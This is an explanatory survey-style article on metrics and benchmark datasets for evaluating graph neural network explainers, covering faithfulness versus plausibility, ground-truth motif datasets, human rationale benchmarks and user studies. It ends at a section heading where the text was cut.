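# Metrics and shared datasets for evaluating explanations of graph neural networks

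## What an explanation of a graph neural network is, and what there is to measure

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. GNNs are widely used, for example to discover antibiotics, estimate travel times in Google Maps and make recommendations on Pinterest (Veličković, 2023, *Everything is Connected*). A trained GNN outputs a prediction without a reason, but people in medicine, fraud detection or chemistry often want one. Since the late 2010s, researchers have therefore developed explainers, which are methods that score or select the edges, nodes or features behind a prediction.

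It is much less clear how to tell whether an explainer's output is good. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), distinguishing explanations that reflect the model from ones that only look right to people is still an unsolved problem.

### How a GNN reaches a prediction

Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. For a paper in a citation network these might record which words the paper contains. The GNN then updates all the nodes in rounds, by message passing. In each round a node collects messages from its neighbours, combines them in a way that does not depend on their order (a sum, say), and computes new numbers for itself. In words, following Veličković's general formula:

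new(u) = φ( old(u), sum over neighbours v of ψ(old(u), old(v)) )

Here ψ is a small neural network that computes the message from v to u, and φ is another that turns the old numbers and the combined messages into new ones. Training sets the weights inside both.

Three nodes form a chain, A–B–C. A starts with the number 1, and B and C start with 0. In each round, every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. After one round A has 1, B has 1 and C has 0. After two rounds A has 2, B has 2 and C has 1. C's number now depends on A's, although no edge joins them. Without the edge A–B, C would end at 0, so that edge is part of the reason for C's final value. In general, after k rounds a node's numbers can depend on anything within k steps of it.

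How the model uses each node's final numbers depends on the task. In a node task, a classifier makes a separate prediction for each node from its numbers, such as the function of each protein in a network of interacting proteins. In a graph task, the model sums or averages the numbers over all the nodes and makes one prediction, such as whether a molecule is toxic. In an edge task, the model uses the numbers of two nodes to predict something about the link between them, such as whether a drug might treat a disease.

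### From a prediction to a subgraph

Anyone can work out by hand which edges in the chain mattered to C. With hundreds of edges and thousands of trained weights, an explainer is needed to identify the edges that mattered.

Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the score of the predicted class changes as each input number changes, and treat inputs with a large rate of change as important. They take little compute, but Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that where the model's output has levelled off, the gradient is a poor measure of what an input contributed. Perturbation-based methods alter the graph and record what happens to the output. The best-known, GNNExplainer, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge, so that the weighted graph preserves as much information as possible about the original prediction. In self-explainable GNNs,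 one part of the model extracts a subgraph and another predicts from it. Other families include methods that fit a simpler substitute model around a single prediction.

Most of these methods give each edge or node a score. To turn the scores into a subgraph, researchers usually keep everything above a threshold or keep the k highest scores. If four edges score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 keeps two of them and a top-three rule keeps three. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, states that no size is the "good" one for an explanation and that a hard cut can leave several disconnected pieces.

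Keeping the scores soft can also cause problems. An edge with weight 0.4 never occurred in the original graph, and Yuan and colleagues warn that such in-between values can introduce new information or noise into the model. Comparing explainers can require another conversion. To compare edge-scoring explainers with node-scoring ones in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) gave each node the average score of its edges. The final metric values depend on these choices as well as on the explainer.

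### The right answer, the model and the reader

One can ask whether a subgraph given as an explanation is the part of the graph that determines the label, whether it is the part the model used, and whether it helps the person who reads it. People often confuse these questions, but their answers can differ.

The first two properties are usually called plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They call it dangerous to conflate the two, because a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. In work on GNNs, plausibility usually has the narrower meaning of agreement with a known pattern. Longa and colleagues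 describe that pattern as one that an accurate GNN "is expected to have learned", though the GNN may have learned a different one.

A chemistry experiment shows how the expectation can fail. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) made up 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to a protein, labelled real molecules by those rules, and trained graph networks on the labels. One rule required three fragments: a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. On molecules held back from training, one network reached an AUROC of 0.995 for this rule, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The team then used a gradient-based explainer to score every atom and compared the scores with the atoms named in the rule. The AUROC for the atom scores, which is the probability that a randomly chosen atom named in the rule outscores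 a randomly chosen other atom, was only 0.70.

The low scores could have meant that the explainer was bad, so McCloskey and colleagues tested the network itself. They chose a molecule that the network rated 0.97 likely to bind, where the explainer had given high scores to ring atoms outside the rule. They altered those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the prediction dropped to 0.20. The network had learned a shortcut, a pattern that tended to accompany the rule in the data, and the explanation that looked wrong had pointed towards it. The edit changed more than one thing, so it does not show that every highlighted atom mattered. But the team found at least one such failure for every rule on which the explanations had scored poorly, so the explainer is unlikely to be the cause of the low scores overall.

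Conversely, an explainer that highlighted the amine, ether and phenyl ring whatever the network did would agree perfectly with the rule but reveal nothing about the network.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an image experiment in which every bird in the training set appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo. The resulting model could tell the backgrounds apart with 97 percent accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. People who saw explanations of its predictions still did not convincingly reject it, although they did reject models with other faults. So an explanation may expose a shortcut without much changing the reader's judgment of the model. Only user studies can show whether people can read explanations drawn as graphs at all.

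Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because there is no ground truth for what a trained model did, as there is for a rule that somebody invented. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting that ground truth to asking the model "what it was thinking about". An explanation can also be faithful but useless. *BAGEL* (2022) notes that the whole input graph is a faithful explanation, so researchers also look at an explanation's size.

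A small subgraph can be sufficient for a model's prediction and still be an unfaithful explanation of it. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" whenever a graph contains at least one edge, and its input is a triangle. Any single edge is sufficient, since the model would answer "yes" to that edge alone, but none is necessary, since two others remain after its removal. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that the smallest sufficient subgraph can score zero on a standard measure of faithfulness that combines sufficiency and necessity. The paper also proves that, under idealised assumptions (perfect accuracy and all-or-nothing selection), popular ways of training self-explainable GNNs optimise for exactly these smallest subgraphs, so building the explanation into the model does not guarantee that it is faithful.

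The single edge would also be an equally good minimal explanation for a model with a different rule, "no node is isolated", so a reader could not tell from it which rule the model used. Azzolin and colleagues find that minimal explanations work better when the label depends on the presence of a motif, a small pattern such as a ring or a star. The smallest sufficient subgraph then stays sufficient however much of the original graph is added back. Much of the research on explaining GNNs assumes tasks of this kind, so its results may make some methods look better than they would on other tasks.

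### Metrics that need the answer and metrics that need only the model

A task-specific metric requires knowing the right explanation for the task. If the makers of a dataset attach a five-node "house" to random graphs and label the graphs by it, one can count how many of the house's edges an explainer found. That count would be meaningless on a citation network, which has no planted house. A task-agnostic metric uses only the model and the explanation. For example, one can delete the edges the explainer marked in any graph, run the model again and record how far the predicted probability falls.

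Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, use "task-agnostic" in a second sense, to describe the explainer. Their example is ToxCast, a collection of 167 prediction tasks about molecules, for which existing learned explainers would need at least 167 separate training runs. Their method trains one explainer on the part of the network that all the tasks share. Such an explainer can still be given a task-specific score.

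Both kinds of metric are common. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) tabulates the criteria used in nineteen earlier papers, of which eleven compared explanations with a ground truth, sixteen measured sufficiency or necessity, and eight did both. But few datasets have ground-truth explanations. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), which introduces an interpretable model, reports plausibility on only two datasets because no others in the study had annotated explanations. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this shortage with a benchmark that assumes no ground truth.

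Researchers disagree about whether to put more trust in metrics based on the model or in agreement with human annotations. Yuan and colleagues argue that metrics should test whether an explanation identifies what is important to the model, regardless of what humans find important. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) instead bases its main results on agreement with human annotations. It argues that deleting parts of a graph may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that the resulting scores can favour explanations with redundant parts. Those are real defects, but agreement with an annotation tests the explainer only if the model uses the annotated part. On the molecules of McCloskey and colleagues, a low score came from the model's use of a shortcut, which accuracy on held-out data did not reveal.

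Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey with the same main title as Yuan's, call for better metrics, both task-agnostic and task-specific. They argue that human experts can judge explanations for images and text by looking at them, but graphs are hard to visualise and hard to understand even for experts. They also want the metrics to be understandable to ordinary users.

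The survey's case for both consists mostly of criticisms of existing scores. Comparison with a ground truth is impossible on most real datasets, and the ground truth may itself be wrong, because people who already knew how the model reasons would not need an explainer. Scores based on deletion work everywhere but are hard to compare across cases, because removing half the edges around a node may change nothing if the node has many neighbours but overturn the prediction if it has few.

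Li and colleagues propose a task-agnostic score called explanation confidence. If the model gives its predicted class probability p on the full graph and q on the explanation alone, the score is 1 − |p − q| / p. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the score is 0.75. Dividing by p is meant to put all cases on one scale from 0 to 1, but the score is negative when q is more than twice p. This can happen when there are many classes and the model is unsure on the full graph. Li and colleagues use the score to measure how many edges an explainer can discard while keeping confidence at a chosen level. They test this on three citation networks, for which the correct explanations are not known.

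Li and colleagues assert the premise about experts without testing any readers, but it is plausible enough, and Yuan and colleagues share it. A reader knows what a word or a patch of an image means, but may not know what a cluster of unlabelled nodes means, and in parts of chemistry and biology nobody knows yet.

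## Can people read explanations drawn as graphs?

Most GNN explainers present their result as a drawing, with circles for nodes, lines for edges, and darker or thicker lines for higher-scoring edges. The reader has to work out from the drawing why the model made its prediction. Few studies have tested these drawings on people, and most of those asked what people like or accept, which is easier to measure than what they understand.

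### Why a drawn subgraph is hard to judge

A graph has no fixed layout. Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024), in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, give this as one reason why people find it hard to compare explanations. For example, the ring A–B–C–D–A looks like a square if its four nodes sit at the corners of a square in that order, but like a bow tie if B and C swap places.

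Graphs are hard to compare because their structure is combinatorial. To check by brute force whether two unlabelled drawings of five nodes show the same graph, a reader might have to try all 120 ways of pairing up the nodes. With ten nodes, there are over 3.6 million ways. People take shortcuts, such as looking first for the node with the most edges, but comparing graphs is still much more work than comparing two highlighted sentences.

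The drawing also leaves out most of the information the model has about each node. In ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 computer science papers, 128 numbers summarise each paper's title and abstract. Colour and size can show one or two of these at most. In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone could draw the whole list. They add that a node in a large graph can have hundreds or thousands of other nodes within two steps of it.

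*Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (BK, Ganesan and colleagues, 2021) reports from experience with industrial applications that end users usually find subgraphs hard to understand, and that even model developers struggle to decide which ones are acceptable. Knowledge of the subject may not be enough either. Habibi and colleagues describe a test of DrugExplorer, which shows explanations as paths through a network of medical knowledge. Experts in finding new uses for drugs wanted more specific details, and they did not find its simplified views useful or close to how they normally reason.

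### Text compared with drawings

Text avoids the layout problem and can include features. Armgaan and colleagues built GnnXemplar, which explains how a GNN treats a whole class of nodes. It picks representative nodes, and a large language model writes a rule that separates the nodes like them from the rest. For example, in a synthetic graph with five-node houses attached, the rule for the tip of a roof is that the node connects only to two "middle" nodes.

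The team then surveyed 60 people with a background in computing or engineering and at least a basic knowledge of machine learning. In each of five questions, participants saw an explanation as text and as a subgraph, and chose the one they preferred. To keep the content equal, the team left node features out of the text. Participants chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the subgraph.

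For one question, the team picked a small, simple subgraph to check that people were not choosing text out of habit. Thirty-six people chose the text and 24 chose the subgraph, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence that simple drawings do as well as text, because 60% of people still chose the text, and a 38 to 22 split on another question, which differs by only two people's choices, was significant.

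The survey measured only preference. Its welcome page said there were no right or wrong answers, so an answer from someone who misread both versions counted as much as one from someone who understood them.

Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, collected ratings instead. They had the language model GPT-4o turn the output of GNNExplainer (a subgraph and a list of important features) into a short narrative. One of the two models they explained predicted whether a basketball player earned more than the median salary, from a graph of 400 players linked through Twitter. The other predicted the ratings of 1,000 films linked by shared actors. For each model, twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners saw GNNExplainer's output alone, the narrative alone, and both together, and rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale.

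The average rating for "understandable" rose from 3.3 for GNNExplainer's output to 4.3 for the narrative, and the rating for suitability for communicating predictions rose from 2.8 to 3.8. Satisfaction and convincingness also improved significantly. Ratings of trust, insight, confidence and likely future use were higher too, but those differences could have been due to chance. The combination of the two beat GNNExplainer's output on all eight statements. It also had a higher average than the narrative alone on every statement, but only the difference in suitability for communication was significant. The drawing may therefore still help readers who have the text.

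Nobody in the study had to use the explanations, for example to predict the model's output for another player. This matters because the narratives contain reasons that GNNExplainer did not supply. For player 57, whom the GNN placed in the high-salary group, small forwards have versatile roles and often earn higher salaries, according to the narrative. All GNNExplainer had done was give that position a high score. It had given a slightly higher score to power forward-center, which the narrative leaves out. The narrative also presents the player's Twitter connections as support for the prediction, even though the connection it describes as heavily weighted is to a player with a low salary.

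A language model can write a persuasive story around almost any list of scores, so a higher rating for convincingness doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is accurate. The convincing but false explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about would also get higher ratings. GnnXemplar's rules are easier to check, because each exists as a short program as well as a sentence. Armgaan and colleagues ran the programs on test nodes and found that they matched the GNN's output 78 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. However, that test didn't cover the language model's translations of the programs, which are what readers see.

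### Can readers recognise a faithful explanation?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, came closest to testing this. They varied the simulatability and counterfactual relevance of explanations for papers in Cora, a citation network. Simulatability is high when the model, given only a small subgraph, predicts nearly the same class probabilities as it does from the full graph. Counterfactual relevance is high when removing a small part of the explanation changes those probabilities a lot.

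The team chose five papers and made two explanations for each, one with high simulatability and one with low. Each explanation also had two reduced versions, one missing a part that mattered more to the model and one missing a part that mattered less. Participants saw a bar chart beside each graph, showing the model's probabilities for the seven topics. They rated how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction, how important each missing part seemed, and how far they would accept the subgraph's probabilities in place of the original ones. The team excluded one person who had given the same answer to everything, which left ratings from ten people.

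People accepted the explanations with low simulatability much less often (t = −6.4). They also found a removed part more convincing as a cause when removing it had changed the output more, and this raised acceptance mainly when simulatability was high. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers first check quickly whether an explanation reproduces the prediction, and think about causes only if it does.

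The result doesn't establish that participants could read the drawings. The bar charts already showed how the model's output had changed, so a participant could have answered the questions by comparing bars and ignoring the graphs. The 100 ratings for each question came from only ten people, so they carry less information than 100 independent judgments would. Participants gave ratings but never had to predict an output they could not see.

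A proper test would hide the model's output and ask readers to predict, after studying an explanation, what the model does when particular edges are removed. Some readers would unknowingly get randomly chosen edges instead of the explainer's. If both groups predicted equally well, readers would not be learning anything about the model from the explanation. No such study seems to have been published for GNNs, although a general search for user studies could easily miss one.

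### Graphs made from pictures and sentences

Explanations are easier to judge when anyone can recognize what the nodes represent. *PGM-Explainer* (2020) describes a test on graphs made from images of handwritten digits, where each node stands for a patch of the image. The patches have fixed positions, so a reader can see whether the marked nodes lie on the digit. People scored explanations of 48 graphs that the GNN had classified correctly. They scored the paper's own method much higher than a simple gradient method or a version of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The paper concludes that the chosen nodes are more intuitive and may also matter more to the GNN. The scores support only the first conclusion, because the raters were looking at digits and could not see what the GNN used.

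Sentences offer a similar advantage. The datasets Graph-SST2, Graph-SST5 and Graph-Twitter represent short texts as graphs, in which each word is a node and edges join grammatically related words. The GNN predicts whether the text is positive or negative, with finer grades in some of the datasets.

*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used Graph-SST2 to rank six explainers by human choice. Each of 70 volunteers answered ten questions drawn from a pool of 32 movie reviews, picking the best explanations of a review's sentiment. PGM-Explainer, which people had rated highly in the study on digits, came last with a score of 1.68, while the best score was 6.42. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models and compared PGM-Explainer with different methods, but they show that a ranking from one user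 study may not hold for another dataset.

Wu and colleagues then used the volunteers' ranking to check two metrics computed from the model. The first feeds the explanation to the model on its own. The second, which they propose, adds a plausible surrounding graph before feeding it in. The rank correlation with the volunteers was 0.657 for the first metric and 0.714 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only six explainers, this difference is tiny and amounts to the sum of squared rank differences falling from 12 to 10. More importantly, the volunteers judged what made a review positive or negative, so their ranking can validate a metric of the model's behaviour only if the model classifies reviews on the same basis as people do.

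### Human rationales in BAGEL

Every new explainer would need a new round of volunteers under this approach. BK and colleagues complain that such studies are expensive and slow, and that people who know a subject well may overlook gaps in an explanation. *BAGEL* replaces the volunteers with existing annotations. Its plausibility test uses 2,000 movie reviews in which people had marked the passages, called human rationales, that showed whether the review was positive or negative. To turn each review into a graph, *BAGEL* drops common words such as "the", makes each remaining word a node, and adds edges between words that occur within three words of each other. The average graph has about 500 nodes. Anyone with a new explainer can compare its output with the marked words.

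If an explainer selects a definite set of words, the metric is F1, which combines precision P (the share of selected words that are in the rationale) with recall R (the share of the rationale that was selected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if a rationale has ten words and the explainer selects eight words, six of which are in the rationale, then P = 0.75, R = 0.6 and F1 = 0.67. *BAGEL* reports a "macro" version, the average of this F1 and the equivalent F1 for the words outside the rationale. For explainers that score every word, it also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which covers all cut-offs.

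The rationales average 165 words, about a third of a review, so random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.33. Excluding the explainer GradCAM, all results across the four GNNs lie between 0.37 and 0.54. Most explainers' scores therefore match the human rationales only slightly better than random scores would.

GradCAM scored 0.67 on all four models, but its F1 was only 0.34 or 0.35, among the lowest in the benchmark. Tied scores could explain this odd combination. If an explainer gives every word the same score, the precision-recall curve has just two points, and the area under the straight line between them is about (1 + 0.33) / 2, or 0.67. Whatever the cause, an identical result on four different models is a reason to inspect the scores before calling GradCAM the most plausible explainer.

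The F1 results have a problem too, because they depend heavily on how many words an explainer selects. PGM-Explainer selected only 25 words per review and scored 0.42 or 0.43. An explainer that selected no words would score about 0.40 by the same calculation.

### Does the model use the words that people marked?

*BAGEL* acknowledges that a model may reach the right answer using words that no annotator marked. It treats plausibility partly as a test of the GNN, and notes that a low score may come from either the GNN or the explainer, with no way to separate the two.

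The benchmark's own results make it possible to check how much this matters, because it also measured faithfulness on the same reviews. It removed the words that each explainer had ranked highest and recorded how far the predicted probability fell, then did the same while keeping only those words. A faithful explanation should cause a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second. These are the results for one of the four GNNs, a graph convolutional network (GCN):

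| Explainer | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Fall when its words are removed | Fall when only its words are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| CAM | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × input | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Leaving aside GradCAM, whose score is doubtful, the two explainers that agreed most with people were the least faithful. Removing the words that CAM ranked highest barely affected the model, while removing those chosen by integrated gradients, which agreed least with people, affected it a great deal. Anyone who picked an explainer for this GNN by its plausibility would probably have picked an unfaithful one.

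GNNExplainer shows the same mismatch on two of the other three GNNs, but on the fourth it is about as faithful as the other explainers. *BAGEL* warns that GNNExplainer learns its node scores together with feature scores, so using the node scores alone may put it at a disadvantage. Deleting words can also produce graphs unlike those the GNN was trained on, which makes the resulting falls less reliable. A more direct test would delete the words that people marked, regardless of which words any explainer chose, and check whether the prediction changed.

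Armgaan and colleagues found the opposite case, a faithful explanation that looks wrong, as McCloskey and colleagues had with molecules. In a network of users of a question-and-answer site, inactive users connect mainly to active ones. But GnnXemplar's rule for the inactive class described users whose neighbours were mostly inactive. The team checked the GNN's predictions and found that it had labelled the active neighbours as inactive too, so the rule had correctly described the model's mistake.

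## Planted motifs: scoring an explanation against a known pattern

Many researchers use synthetic data to avoid relying on human annotations, such as the marked reviews in *BAGEL*. They generate a random graph, attach a small motif such as a five-node house, and assign labels based on the motif. They then know exactly what explains the label. But the motif may not explain the model's prediction, because a GNN can learn to predict the same label in another way.

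### How the datasets are built

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, the paper that introduced the explainer of that name, published four datasets that later work has copied widely. They made the first, BA-Shapes, in four steps:

1. Generate a base graph of 300 nodes by the Barabási–Albert (BA) method, which adds nodes one at a time and tends to link each new node to nodes that already have many links.
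2. Attach 80 houses to randomly chosen nodes of the base graph. A house is a square with a triangular roof, so it has five nodes and six edges.
3. Add random edges as noise, one for every ten nodes. The graph now has 700 nodes, so that makes 70 edges.
4. Label each node as the top of a house, the middle of a house, the bottom of a house, or part of the base graph.

The nodes have no features, so the GNN has to predict a node's label from the edges around it. For a node in a house, the ground-truth explanation is the six edges of that house.

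The other three datasets vary this design. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives the nodes features. The GNN has to predict both a node's position and which of the two graphs it belongs to, for a total of eight classes. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node cycles to a binary tree, and the GNN only has to tell cycle nodes from tree nodes. Tree-Grid replaces the cycles with 3-by-3 grids.

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced BA-2Motifs, a dataset of 1,000 small graphs for graph classification. Half the graphs have a house attached to a BA base graph and half have a five-node cycle, and the motif determines the label of the whole graph. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that each graph has 25 nodes, so 20 belong to the base. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability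 in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) specifies that every node has the same ten features, all equal to 0.1, so the features carry no information. Both 2026 papers use the dataset.

The published descriptions contain some errors. The 2020 paper gives the size of BA-2Motifs as 800 graphs in its text and 1,000 in its table. The same table lists 871 nodes for Tree-Cycles. A binary tree of depth eight, the depth that *GCExplainer* (2021) gives, has 511 nodes. Adding 80 six-node cycles would bring the total to 991, while adding 60 would give 871. Anyone who compares results across papers should therefore check that the papers used the same dataset files.

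### Comparing two sets of edges

Ying and colleagues treat scoring as a classification problem. Every edge is either inside the motif or outside it, and the explainer's scores are predictions of which. If the explainer returns a definite subgraph, one can compute precision and recall as *BAGEL* does, with edges in place of words. The Jaccard index counts wrong edges and missed edges together in one number:

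Jaccard index = (edges in both the explanation and the motif) / (edges in at least one of them)

Suppose explainer A returns six edges for a node in a house motif, four of them correct, and explainer B returns only the three edges of the roof.

| Explainer | Edges returned | Correct edges | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
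| B | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Explainers A and B have the same Jaccard index, although A's explanation includes two wrong edges and B's includes none. B has higher precision and A has higher recall. Either metric can mislead when used alone, because an explainer can get perfect precision by returning one correct edge, or perfect recall by returning the whole graph.

Many papers report an "accuracy" score, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Li and colleagues define it as precision. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that other papers used the word for an AUROC or for the proportion of explanations that were correct.

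Because precision depends on how many edges an explainer returns, researchers usually cut the explanation to the size of the motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that this reveals part of the answer, since nobody knows in advance how many edges the right explanation of a real prediction has. They recommend choosing the cut-off by trying several on a separate set of examples.

### Scoring without a cut-off

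AUROC needs no cut-off because it compares the score of every motif edge with that of every outside edge. Suppose explainer A scores the six house edges 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and four outside edges 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. Its top six edges then include four house edges, as in the table. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a house edge and an outside edge. The first four house edges have the higher score in all 16 of their pairs, and the other two have the higher score in two pairs each, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

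Adding 90 more outside edges with scores close to zero leaves the top six edges unchanged but raises the AUROC to 560/564, or 0.99, because nearly every pair now includes one of these easily rejected edges. The area under the precision-recall curve stays at about 0.91, since edges that score below every motif edge don't affect it.

Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how much this matters for GNNExplainer. The first three rows are for BA-Shapes and the last is for Tree-Cycles:

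| Nodes explained | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Recall, top 6 edges | Recall, top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Middle of house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

GNNExplainer's AUROC on houses is 0.98, which is almost perfect, but its top six edges for a middle node include only about half of the house. The top 20 would include most of it, though at least 14 of them would be wrong because the house has only six edges. An area under the precision-recall curve of 0.51 is still much better than chance when the motif is a small part of the node's surroundings, so the explainer did pick out the motif, but less cleanly than its AUROC suggests.

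Himmelhuber and colleagues also fed the reduced explanations back into the GNN. For top nodes, the GNN changed its prediction 66 percent of the time when given only the six edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest. Across all of BA-Shapes, the prediction changed 19 percent of the time with GNNExplainer and 18 percent with PGExplainer, the method introduced with BA-2Motifs. An explanation can therefore overlap substantially with the house and still fail to reproduce the prediction. They suggest always checking whether the prediction changes and, if it does, moving on to the next-best explanation.

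### How the planted answer can be wrong

All of these scores depend on the assumption that the model uses the planted motif. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) states this assumption to justify using AUROC, saying that a well-trained GNN "should follow those predefined explanations". Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) had already argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that the assumption often fails. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarizes the pitfalls they identified.

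Scoring against a planted motif can penalize a correct explanation if the GNN has a default class. On BA-2Motifs, for example, a GNN could predict "cycle" unless it detects a house. The cycle would then contribute nothing to the prediction, so a perfect explainer would not need to mark it. If that explainer scored 1.0 on the house graphs and 0.5 (chance) on the cycle graphs, its average would be 0.75, even though it had made no mistakes.

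Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. If a model can recognise a house from part of it, a faithful explanation may leave out the rest and score lower as a result. The same happens when a graph contains several motifs and any one of them is enough for the label. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that an explanation can look worse than it is when compared with only one of several right answers.

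A trivial method that ignores the model can also score well. Suppose a house is linked to the base graph at a bottom node and no random edge touches the house. The nodes within two steps of the top node are then exactly the five nodes of the house, so a method that returned everything within two steps would get a perfect score for the top node. *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that PageRank, which also ignores the model, beat most explainers on these datasets.

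Finally, the GNN may be poorly trained, or its architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. In either case, an explainer that describes the model correctly can get a low score. Poor training is easy to rule out by checking the GNN's accuracy, but the other problems can occur even in a GNN that makes no errors.

Faber and colleagues still preferred comparing explanations with known answers to deleting parts of a graph, so they designed three datasets to avoid these pitfalls. In one, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and the GNN predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected node. The right explanation is the shortest path between the two. If there is only one such path, deleting any of its edges changes the distance, so none of the path is redundant. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) reuses this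 task and keeps only nodes with a unique shortest path.

Another of the three datasets tests how explainers handle negative evidence, which is anything in the graph that counts against the predicted class. Suppose a model predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and a node has three red neighbours, one blue one and several grey ones. The blue neighbour counts against the prediction "red", while the grey ones are irrelevant to it, and a good explainer should distinguish between them. The third dataset is about communities, which are groups of densely linked nodes.

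No explainer did well on all three. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and the two methods designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, did poorly.

He, Rafiey and colleagues explain why GNNExplainer cannot distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence. GNNExplainer adjusts the weight of each edge in small steps to make the original prediction more certain. For a simplified GNN with two classes, they prove that if extra weight on an edge always counts against the predicted class, the best weight for that edge is 0. The weight of an irrelevant edge also moves towards 0, because GNNExplainer usually includes a penalty on the size of the explanation. As a result, the blue neighbour and the grey ones get about the same score. Running the explainer again with "blue" as the target class would show the difference. The low score here therefore reflects a limitation of GNNExplainer's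 method.

### Smaller motifs that also give the right prediction

Himmelhuber and colleagues looked for redundant evidence in BA-Shapes itself. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network, fed it different pieces of the graph around a node, and measured the entropy of its output:

entropy = −(sum over classes of p × log p)

Here p is the predicted probability of a class. Entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely, so a good explanation should give low entropy. For middle nodes, the average entropy was 0.96 with the house, 0.93 with everything the GNN could use as input, and 1.24 with the node alone. For top nodes, it was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with the node alone, so adding the other four nodes of the house barely reduced the entropy.

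Himmelhuber and colleagues then tried smaller pieces of the house for the left middle node. Like the full house, the roof triangle and the square below it each led to the right prediction in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy. The team concludes that the full house is not the best ground truth for these nodes, because a simpler explanation works as well.

This would break the tie between the two explainers in the worked example, even though neither explainer has changed. If the roof is the right answer, explainer B's Jaccard index rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Explainer A's cannot exceed 0.5, because at most three of its six edges belong to the roof.

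However, the experiment does not establish that the model uses only the roof. The square also works, so the model may respond to both. As Azzolin and colleagues showed with their triangle example, a subgraph can be sufficient for a prediction without being a faithful explanation of it.

The remedy that Himmelhuber and colleagues propose has the same problem. For each class, they would search through candidate motifs and take as ground truth the one that best combines low entropy with correct predictions. This makes the ground truth depend on the model, which is an improvement. But GNNExplainer is also designed to find low entropy, so the new ground truth could favour it over methods with other aims. The search also feeds the model isolated fragments, although the model was trained on a graph of 700 nodes.

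### A second rule that fits the labels

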